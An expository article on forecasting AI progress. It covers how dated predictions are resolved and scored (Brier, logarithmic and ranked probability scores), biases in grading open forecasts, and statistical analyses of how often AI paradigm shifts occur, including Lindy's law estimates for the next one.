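# Forecast horizons for AI progress and how to score predictions of when disruption will come

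## Horizons, paradigm shifts and how a dated prediction is scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence systems will reach given abilities, when one method of building them will replace another, and when their use will change work and industry. Attendees of the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research in the 1950s, answered a poll about future progress, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda drawn up with a panel of experts. Forecasts now come from surveys of researchers, websites where volunteers post probabilities, extrapolated trends in test scores and computing power, and written scenarios. Their horizons range from a few months to several decades.

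It is hard to judge how far to trust any of them because few earlier AI forecasts have been checked against events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The experts behind the 2020 agenda had a similar worry. They rated the importance of several dozen research questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and how best to validate forecasts of AI progress had the highest mean rating, 4.62, although only eight of them rated it.

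### Forecast horizon

A forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2020 about 2050 has a horizon of thirty years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define the near term as under two years, the medium term as two to five years and the long term as over five years. They set these boundaries in a footnote because there was no agreed definition, and did not derive them from data on accuracy.

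The five-year line agrees with *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about forecasting tournaments, which puts the limit of geopolitical prediction at roughly five years. But Moore's law, which describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, remained a good guide to the semiconductor industry for nearly fifty years. Error tends to grow with the horizon, at a rate that depends on what is being forecast.

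A single answer can cover several horizons. Someone who states on 1 January 2024 the chance that an event will happen by the end of each year from 2024 to 2027 has made one near-term forecast and three medium-term ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "horizon" in an unrelated sense. The "METR time horizon" it publishes is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.

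### Paradigm shifts and disruptions

A paradigm shift in AI is a change in the basic method developers use to build the leading systems. It can happen at three levels. The broadest is the whole approach. In the early 2010s, deep learning displaced programs that relied on rules and features written by engineers. In deep learning, a network of many layers learns from examples what to look for. The next level is the architecture, or the design of the network. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It processes all the words of a passage in parallel, and it replaced networks that read one word after another. The narrowest level is the training method. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which it had trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering.

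These levels are nested. OpenAI's o1 is a transformer, and transformers are a form of deep learning, so a new training method can arrive without changing the architecture or the broader approach. Counting shifts at every level gives a higher total than counting only changes of whole approach. It may also make change seem to be accelerating when it isn't, because people remember small recent changes more easily than small old ones. Anyone making a claim about how often paradigms change therefore needs to say which level they are counting.

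A disruption is an event that overturns an existing practice. It may be a capability milestone, such as the gold-medal score that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It may also be a change of method within AI, as when developers of translation software replaced word-by-word networks with transformers. A third kind is an effect on jobs or industries, such as a collapse in demand for radiologists because software reads the scans, though this has not happened.

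Forecasts of these events can differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation, and attribute part of the disagreement about dates to people predicting different events. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Different phrasings of the same definition can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years, so wording leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained.

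### Resolution

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether the predicted event happened. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of well-known predictions with verdicts checked by two language models, sets a precise criterion for the Olympiad gold medal. An AI system built before the contest must score at or above the gold cut-off under competition conditions, at an Olympiad no later than 2025.

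The list scores a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, less satisfactorily. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The list counts the prediction as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and as failed if their number kept growing. Their number grew, so the list scores the prediction as a miss. But the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software read scans better than doctors did in 2021, and half of Hinton's remark was about that capability.

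The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research project on crowd judgment, shows some of the rules that tournament organisers have to settle beforehand. An event counts from the day it occurs, even if the press reports it later. The first release of a statistic stands even if the agency later revises it. In a serious dispute, the staff may consult outside experts or void the question. The staff also concede that narrow criteria, though easy to rule on, can miss important ways an event might happen.

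Scoring predictions about AI poses additional difficulties. Levermore (2023) graded a 2016 survey in which experts had predicted when 32 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe this, so Levermore counted public demonstrations instead and judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached by February 2023. The 90% interval was 7 to 15, so the count was uncertain even in hindsight. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that even a long record of test scores may not measure one stable quantity. If maintainers revise a benchmark, a forecast that some model will pass 90% can be right on one version and wrong on the other.

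### Scoring a single probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, and one who picks numbers at random averages 0.33. Some organisations use a doubled scale. GJ Open, for example, adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", so the same 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens, and the worst score is 2. Readers therefore need to check which version was used before comparing published Brier scores.

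Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its slope as p varies is 2(p − q). The slope is zero only where p equals q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Some plausible scoring rules reward people for exaggerating their confidence. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, another large forecasting site, gives the example of a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to what happened. If you are predicting whether a die will land on six, the honest answer of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80.

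Even an ideal forecaster, for whom p equals q, has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for events with a 90% chance and 0.25 for coin tosses. Hard questions thus produce poor scores even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Staff at Metaculus used this argument to defend the site's record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, where the crowd's forecast had scored 0.207 and critics had called it close to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 40% forecasts come true 40% of the time, would on average score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true chance between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus had an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic is right. Because scores depend on the difficulty of the questions, forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same ones.

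The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. If two people gave probabilities of 99% and 99.9% to an event that then failed to occur, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of zero would score minus infinity, and no later forecast could raise their total. This is one reason Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

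### Scoring a whole distribution over dates

A complete forecast of timing gives, for every date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. "A 50% chance by 2030" is one point on that cumulative probability curve. To score the forecast, a grader picks a series of checkpoint dates, computes the Brier score at each from the cumulative probability and whether the event has happened yet, and adds up the scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives the formula under its usual name, the ranked probability score.

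Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2024, 30% by the end of 2025, 60% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2027. Forecaster B gives 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for the same dates. The event happens in mid-2025.

| Checkpoint | Happened yet? | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | No (0) | 10% | 0.0100 | 5% | 0.0025 |
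| End of 2025 | Yes (1) | 30% | 0.4900 | 10% | 0.8100 |
| End of 2026 | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.1600 | 20% | 0.6400 |
| End of 2027 | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.0400 | 30% | 0.4900 |
| Sum | | | **0.70** | | **1.94** |

A does much better, although A also thought the event was more likely than not to come after 2025. B scored slightly better than A at the end of 2024 but worse at every later checkpoint. If the event had not happened by the end of 2027, the sums would have been 1.10 for A and 0.14 for B. One event is therefore weak evidence about who is the better forecaster, and judging that requires many events.

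The logarithmic score can also grade these forecasts, but it uses only the probability that each forecaster gave to the correct year. A put 20% on 2025 (30 minus 10) and scores −1.61; B put 5% on it and scores −3.00. Suppose a forecaster C put 5% on 2025, 90% on 2026 and 5% on 2027. C was nearly right, yet gets the same −3.00 as B. The sum over checkpoints separates them, giving C 0.91 and B 1.94. GJ Open uses a special scoring rule for questions with three or more date ranges because its ordinary Brier score gives no credit for a near miss.

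Adding checkpoints makes the sum larger, so sums are comparable only between forecasts scored at the same checkpoints. As the checkpoints get closer together, with each weighted by the time it covers, the sum approaches an integral called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Metaculus rescales each question's range to between 0 and 1, which makes the CRPS an average Brier score over all possible cut-offs. On 88 resolved AI questions that asked for a number or a date, the crowd scored 0.096, while a flat distribution over the permitted range would have scored 0.172.

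Graders often don't have a full probability curve to score. The experts in the 2016 survey gave only the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone being reached. Levermore scored these forecasts at a single checkpoint, five and a half years after the survey, and rounded down to the nearest stated probability. An expert who gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten was therefore counted as having said 10%. The resulting Brier score was 0.21. The score was worse when Levermore recalculated it as if the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29). This suggests that the experts' estimate of the overall pace was better than either alternative, though the test covered only 32 milestones and the rounding was rough.

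### Baselines and the pace ratio

A prediction's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule, or baseline. The usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues".

The "no change" rule gives 0% to any event that has not yet happened, and for a measured quantity it repeats today's value. In the example above, it would have been perfect at the end of 2024 and wrong at the three later checkpoints, for a sum of 3.00. A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on a baseline like this. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023), a paper on weather prediction, subtracts the forecaster's score from the baseline's and divides the result by the baseline's score, so anything above zero is an improvement. Against "no change", A has a skill of 0.77 and B has 0.35. Saying 50% every time would have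 scored 1.00, and against that baseline A has 0.30 and B has −0.94. B's skill is positive or negative depending on the baseline, so a grader who picks the baseline after the event can reach either result.

For rare events, a forecast of "no change" is surprisingly hard to beat. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year until it occurs. It takes fifty years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly zero. The Brier score barely corrects this when the catastrophe comes. After 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, the forecaster who said 2% every year has a total of 0.98 and the one who said zero has 1.00. On the logarithmic score, the totals are −4.9 and minus infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore better for judging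 forecasts of a sudden break, such as an unannounced change of paradigm.

The baseline forecast "the trend continues" extends a measured line. Its best-known success in AI is a forecast by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their textbook (1995). According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, extending the line correctly gave 1997 as the year a machine would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The baseline fails at a trend break, a date at which the slope of the trend changes. A forecaster who claims to foresee such breaks should be able to beat the baseline, and otherwise adds nothing to it.

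Scenarios and growth curves often come without probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. They can instead be scored with a pace ratio, the speed of events relative to the forecast. A ratio of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The term follows AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which put progress on the measurable parts of the group's scenario AI 2027 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. One way to calculate the ratio is to take the level actually reached, find how long the forecast gave for reaching it, and divide that by the time it really took. Suppose a quantity was forecast to start at 1 and double every six months, but its actual value after twelve months is 2. The forecast value was 2 after six months, so the ratio is 0.5. Comparing the gains instead would give one third, because the quantity rose by 1 and the forecast rise was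 3. The two methods diverge on curves that steepen, so a published ratio should come with its method.

The pace ratio gives a provisional grade long before the final date. If the ratio stays at 0.5 and events follow the forecast path, an event predicted for three years after the forecast would happen after six. A paradigm shift can change both the ratio and the path.

### The selection trap, and forecasts that are still open

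At any moment, some predicted events have happened, some deadlines have passed, and many forecasts are still open. Grading only the settled forecasts biases the results, and the direction of the bias depends on what the grader counts as settled.

Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached can make forecasts look too late even when the forecasters judged the overall pace correctly. For example, if twenty milestones will arrive one a year for twenty years, forecasters who can't tell which will come first would sensibly give each a median date ten years away. After five years, five milestones will have arrived, all before their median dates, so every graded forecast will look too late.

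*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that 7 of 41 questions about the dates of AI events had resolved, 6 of them earlier than the crowd expected. According to the analysis, this cannot show that the crowd tends to predict dates that are too late, because questions about events expected far in the future can only have resolved already if the event came early.

The same practice makes forecasters who habitually predict dates that are too early look better than they are. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated product failures. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while another had the same information but consistently predicted failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those cases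 were scored, the biased forecaster scored better, with a mean CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315.

Scoring only predictions whose deadlines have passed biases the sample toward short-range forecasts. Suppose ten experts each name a different year for the same event, from 2025 to 2034, and by the end of 2027 it has not happened. Three experts have been wrong so far, all of them too early, and we can't yet tell whether any of the other seven were too late. AI Forecast Ledger had settled 5 of its 11 predictions by September 2026 and reported one hit and four misses. All five had target dates of 2025 or earlier, so the 20% success rate applies only to bold claims about the near future and doesn't measure the accuracy of the six predictions with later dates.

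The remedy is to fix the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes and to keep every forecast on it. How an open one counts depends on its form:

- A distribution over dates gets a score at every checkpoint that has passed, with 0 as the outcome wherever the event had not yet happened. Later checkpoints stay blank. If the event in the worked example had still not happened at the end of 2025, A would stand at 0.10 and B at 0.01.
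- A single median date can also get a provisional score. The grader replaces any date beyond the cut-off, forecast or actual, with the cut-off itself and then measures the gap. With a cut-off at the end of 2026 and no event so far, a median of 2040 has no error yet and a median of the end of 2024 is already two years out.
- A bare deadline, such as "by 2027", stays open until the event happens or the year ends. It is neither a hit nor a miss, and the number of open forecasts belongs next to the success rate.

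Taggart and colleagues show that the first two procedures preserve forecasters' incentive to be honest. In their simulation, scoring all 10,000 cases up to a six-month cut-off again gave the better forecaster the better score, 0.232 against 0.275. They also prove that no such method exists for forecasts of a mean date, so surveys meant to be graded early should ask for medians.

A grader can also compare the number of events that forecasters expected by today with the number that happened. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities they gave to each event happening by today, so it counts open cases as well as closed ones. Levermore used this kind of calculation to estimate that the experts of 2016 had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones, compared with the 10 judged to have happened. Publishers can avoid the problem of open cases by giving all their predictions the same deadline.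 The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them all a year later. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

A related bias arises during forecasting, so careful grading does not remove it. If an event can happen on any day before a deadline, a forecaster who gives it a high probability may be rewarded early, while one who doubts it must wait until the deadline passes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that anyone who prefers earlier rewards then gains by overstating the chance of early occurrence, even under a strictly proper score. In the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters, they found that events given a 25% chance came true 23.2% of the time if they had a scheduled date, such as elections, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen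 at any point before a deadline.

The difference persisted after the pair balanced the topics and compared forecasters only with themselves, so over-optimism about technology does not seem to explain it, even though technological questions are more often unscheduled. Most AI milestones are unscheduled events, so a crowd's probability of a breakthrough by some near date is probably a little high. How much to lower it is less clear, because only 3% of the unscheduled forecasts in the data were about AI.

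## How often AI has changed paradigm

One way to look for paradigm shifts is to track how often particular words appear in AI papers from year to year. The magazine MIT Technology Review did this in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), using the abstract of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an open archive of research papers, up to 18 November 2018.

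Three changes stood out. By the early 2000s, researchers had moved from knowledge-based systems, which apply rules written by people, to machine learning, in which programs extract their own rules from data. Among the hundred most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" had grown most. In the early 2010s, neural networks overtook other forms of machine learning, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines. The turning point came in 2012, when a deep-learning program won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. In the last few years of the data, the share of papers mentioning reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards and penalties, grew quickly.

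### One technique per decade

Hao also described a longer pattern in which a different technique dominated each decade. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The abstracts cannot support most of this pattern because the archive's AI section starts in 1993. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao's analysis found steady competition among several methods, which is evidence against the pattern.

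Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different. Hao took this to mean that the era of deep learning might soon end. The forecast has no probability and no firm date, so a grader has to supply both. Deep learning still underlies the leading AI models in December 2026, nearly eight years later. The forecast was wrong if "soon" meant within a few years, but it stays open for another three years if "soon" meant some time in the 2020s.

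The decade pattern can be roughly scored by converting it to a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event which has not yet happened will happen. One shift per decade is about 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one shift between January 2019 and now was 1 − e^(−0.79), or about 55%. With no shift in that period, a forecaster who had said 55% would have a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0 for the "no change" baseline. That isn't strong evidence against the pattern, since the same forecast gave a 45% chance of no shift.

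Hao's finding about reinforcement learning has held up better. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on human ratings and to train reasoning models, though they apply it to deep networks rather than replacing them. The study missed the change of architecture. Hao's article does not mention the transformer, which dates from 2017, well within the period the abstracts covered. Word counts show a shift only after many researchers have adopted the new method.

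### What Kuhn's concepts add

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean more than a popular technique. Cristianini (2014) applied Kuhn's concepts to AI and analysed the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. On this account, researchers learn what counts as a good question and a good answer from a few admired success stories. A paradigm shift happens when new stories replace the old ones and change the field's goals, methods and expectations. The most recent shift Cristianini identified was the move to data-driven methods centred on machine learning. Hao later found the same shift in a different set of documents, so it is unlikely that an unusual mix of papers explains either finding.

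Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also follows Kuhn and counts four paradigms. Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, lasted from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. They lost ground because extracting and combining the rules took years. Machine learning followed in the late 1980s and 1990s, but people still had to turn raw images and text into features that a program could use. Deep learning removed much of that work. Dhar's fourth paradigm, "general intelligence", consists of models trained once on very broad data and then used for many tasks.

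It is debatable whether Dhar's fourth paradigm is a new one. Dhar counts it because it turned AI from a set of single-purpose applications into a general tool, but Dhar's own summary shows that the method is still a deep neural network. Without it, there have been three paradigms since the mid-1960s. Hao counts more because Hao separates the symbolic methods of the 1970s from the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, and Bayesian networks from support vector machines.

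### A list with shrinking gaps

In May 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander published a list on which AI paradigm shifts seem to come faster and faster. The list is in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities across the board, would need a new paradigm. The levels in the table are not Alexander's.

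| Date | Landmark | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Whole approach |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron, a network with layers between input and output | Architecture |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Whole approach |
| 2017 | Transformer and large language models | Architecture |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human ratings of their answers | Training method |
| 2024 | Models that reason step by step and use more computing power when answering | Training method |

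If we use 1955 as the date for the 1950s, the gaps between paradigm changes are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Each gap after the 43-year one, which began in 1967, is shorter than the one before.

Alexander compiled the list to show which discoveries led to today's language models, and compared it to an evolutionary tree. It therefore omits expert systems, which dominated AI for about two decades, as well as Bayesian networks and support vector machines. The list also moves from broad changes to narrow ones. Its two landmarks from the 2020s are both training methods, and it includes no training method from before 2022.

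Today's models also build on earlier methods. Backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, became widely known in 1986, and developers still use it to train deep networks. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, introduced in 1997, reads text one word at a time and retains information from earlier words. Adding these two splits the 43-year gap, and the gaps become 12, 19, 11, 13, 7, 5 and 2 years. The only remaining sign of acceleration is the run of short gaps after 2010.

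### Testing the dates for a trend

The Laplace test checks whether events cluster towards the end of a period. If shifts came at a constant rate over T years, their dates would be spread evenly at random. A single date would then have a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of T/√12, and the average of n dates would have a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The test statistic is the distance of the actual average from the midpoint, in units of that standard deviation:

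U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

A positive U means that the events came late in the period. By convention, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as evidence of a trend, because a constant rate would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

If the period runs from 1950 to 2026, T is 76 and the midpoint is 38. Alexander's six dates fall 5, 17, 60, 67, 72 and 74 years after the start, with an average of 49.2. The standard deviation is 76/√72, or 8.96, so U is 11.2/8.96, about 1.25. A constant rate would give a value at least this far from zero about 21% of the time. Other lists give very different results over the same period:

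| Shifts counted | Gaps in years | U |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's six | 12, 43, 7, 5, 2 | 1.25 |
| The same, with backpropagation and LSTM | 12, 19, 11, 13, 7, 5, 2 | 1.19 |
| Alexander's, without the two training methods | 12, 43, 7 | −0.07 |
| Hao's six reigning techniques (1955, then 1970 to 2010 by decade) | 15, 10, 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 |
| Whole approaches only (expert systems 1965, machine learning 1990, deep learning 2012) | 25, 22 | 0.08 |

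The two training methods account for all of the apparent acceleration in Alexander's list. Hao's list also has six entries but points slightly towards a slowdown, because it includes no new technique from the 2020s. Counting Dhar's fourth paradigm as a whole approach that began in 2023 would raise the last figure to 0.87.

None of these values reaches 1.96, but the rate may still have changed, because the test often misses real trends when there are few events. In *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process*, Bain, Engelhardt and Wright (1983) simulated series in which the rate rose exponentially and about ten events were expected. When the rate rose elevenfold over the period, the Laplace test detected the rise 66% of the time, even with a more lenient threshold of about 1.64. With six events and the 1.96 threshold, the chance of detection is about one in three,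 according to a normal approximation.

A higher U would not prove that change was speeding up either. The test assumes that shifts arrive independently, but one discovery in AI often prompts the next, and the resulting clusters can look like a trend. U also depends on the starting date, rising to 1.91 if the period starts with the first neural networks in 1955 and the test covers the five later landmarks. A more serious problem is that the 5% error rate applies only if nobody chose the dates with the pattern in mind.

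People remember small steps better when they are recent, so they can overcount recent changes. They can also miss recent major shifts, which often take years to recognise. Hao, for example, did not mention the transformer. Something already published may therefore be missing from the list for the 2020s.

### How much came from a few changes

Weighting each shift by its effect avoids counting a new training method the same as a new architecture. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for training efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same performance. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the team tried to identify which innovations were responsible.

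They first took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as how it encodes word positions. Most changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The modern transformer's advantage over a version without the main improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

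Extending these curves to the computing power of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352. A 2022 finding that developers should increase training data in step with model size contributes another factor of 3.7. Developers had previously put more of their extra computing power into larger models. Because efficiency gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms. On that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two changes together account for 88%.

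Those shares cover only the 3,360-fold gain that the team could explain, and the earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. Even if the missing part came entirely from small improvements, the transformer would account for 59% of the logarithmic gain and the two changes together for 72%. The extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the 2023 figure depends on a small measured difference between two curves. The two changes kept a majority share when the team varied that difference by 25% either way, but better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed it further. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

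Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has been more punctuated than smooth, which seems to conflict with older evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found mostly incremental gains that formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years.

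Part of the answer may be that a sudden invention can produce a smooth trend. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Because the transformer's advantage increases with computing power, a single invention in 2017 would have yielded larger measured gains each year afterwards. Forecasters therefore can't infer a steady supply of new ideas from a steady curve. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one example from the study, a recent type of transformer improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

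If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that the usual model is wrong to assume algorithms help equally at every scale. But it also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because computing power was growing. If so, a slowdown might lead them to look for other kinds of improvement, and the past record would overstate how much algorithmic progress would slow.

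Alexander's list of landmarks only partly matches the measured gains. It omits the rebalancing of data and model size, and it includes training on human ratings, which changes a model's behaviour without making its initial training more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, one architecture change outweighed everything else the team could measure. A single event can show that such shifts matter, but it gives little idea of how often they happen.

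### Lindy's law and the next shift

Alexander estimates the wait for the next shift from the time since the last one. He uses Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after an anecdote about comedians' careers.

The rule has a short derivation. Suppose a period without a new shift has lasted T years and will last W more. The physicist Richard Gott proposed treating the present as a random moment in such a period. The fraction that has already passed, T/(T + W), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait W is longer than t exactly when that fraction is below T/(T + t), so:

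P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

This probability is one half when t = T, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. It is three quarters when t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the shift comes within a third of the elapsed time. The chance that it takes more than 3T is also 25%.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median of nine more years for a shift of similar size, or 2035, with a 25% chance by 2029. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before 2026, so the median for a shift that large is 2042, with a 25% chance by 2031. He concludes that even people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should see a 25% chance of that paradigm within three to five years. The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years for a shift the size of the transformer, or 48 years for one the size of deep learning.

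Ord derives the rule without assuming that the present is a random moment. Suppose the hazard rate k is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be any value from 0 to some maximum K. For a given k, the chance of T years without a shift is e^(−kT). Averaged over all values of k, the chance is (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT), which is close to 1/(KT) when KT is large. Dividing the value at T + t by the value at T gives T/(T + t) again.

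On this reading, a year without a shift is evidence that the rate was low all along, rather than something that physically makes the next shift less likely. A yearly version, Laplace's law of succession, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen in the next year after n years without one. That is 9% for a shift the size of the transformer and 6% for one the size of deep learning.

### Does the rule suit AI?

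Gott's formula assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, and this assumption can fail badly. In *Against the Copernicans*, Brian Weatherson (2007) noted that the World Wide Web was then about fifteen years old, so the formula gave it less than an even chance of surviving until around 2025. Weatherson offered to bet on its survival and would have won. The web was growing fast, which was better evidence about its future than its age.

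Weatherson also showed that the formula can contradict itself. Suppose play A has run for longer than play B. The two plays have been running together for exactly as long as B has been running, so the formula gives the same chance that both will still be running at a later date as that B will. This implies the absurd conclusion that if B is still running then, A is certain to be running too.

The conclusion happens to be true for deep learning and the transformer, because transformers are a form of deep learning and can't outlast it as the leading method. But the formula also implies that the nine-year-old transformer is certain to last as long as the four-year-old method of training on human ratings, which is wrong because developers could easily keep the method and apply it to a new architecture.

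Another weakness of the rule is that a shift never becomes due, because each year without one moves the median date two years later. In 2018 the rule would have given a median date of 2019 for the next shift as large as the transformer, and in 2021 it would have given 2025. Nothing has yet replaced the transformer, so the medians calculated from 2018 to 2021 were all too early, while those from 2022 onwards are still open. These misses don't refute the rule, since its early medians will always be too early when a period turns out to be long.

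Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander was extrapolating from a single data point and ignoring the earlier gaps. One suggested a model of repeated events and guessed that it would be hard to get a median wait of more than a decade or two. If shifts occur at a constant rate, and every rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n shifts in T years, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is (T/(T + t))^(n+1). This reduces to Lindy's law when n = 0.

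Alexander's list has four shifts at the level of architecture or above since 1950. For these, the formula gives a median wait of 11 years and a 25% chance of another within 4.5 years, compared with Alexander's 9 and 3. For the three changes of whole approach, it gives a median of 14 years and a 25% chance within just under 6, compared with 16 and a little over 5. Using the full record barely changes the estimates, so the objection about a single data point barely weakens Alexander's numbers, although both methods still depend on someone's list of which shifts count.

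The rate of paradigm change may not be constant. In Kuhn's account, unsolved problems accumulate until researchers abandon a paradigm, which would make an old paradigm more vulnerable than a young one. Problems might surface late because assumptions that are harmless in one domain can cause trouble when developers apply the same methods in another (AIhub, *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, 2020, based on Cristianini's later work).

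Ord shows that if the hazard rate rises in proportion to a paradigm's age, and only the steepness is unknown, the chance of a wait longer than t becomes (T/(T + t))², where T is the paradigm's current age. The median wait for a shift the size of the transformer then falls from nine years to under four, and for one the size of deep learning from sixteen to under seven. If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, Lindy's law no longer holds. Ord recommends the law as a starting estimate when little else is known, and expects other methods to do better as information comes in.

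The opposite worry is that researchers have already found the easiest ideas, so the next shift will take longer. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, whose extra work usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI systems are beginning to help, he expects shifts to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts and treats its estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

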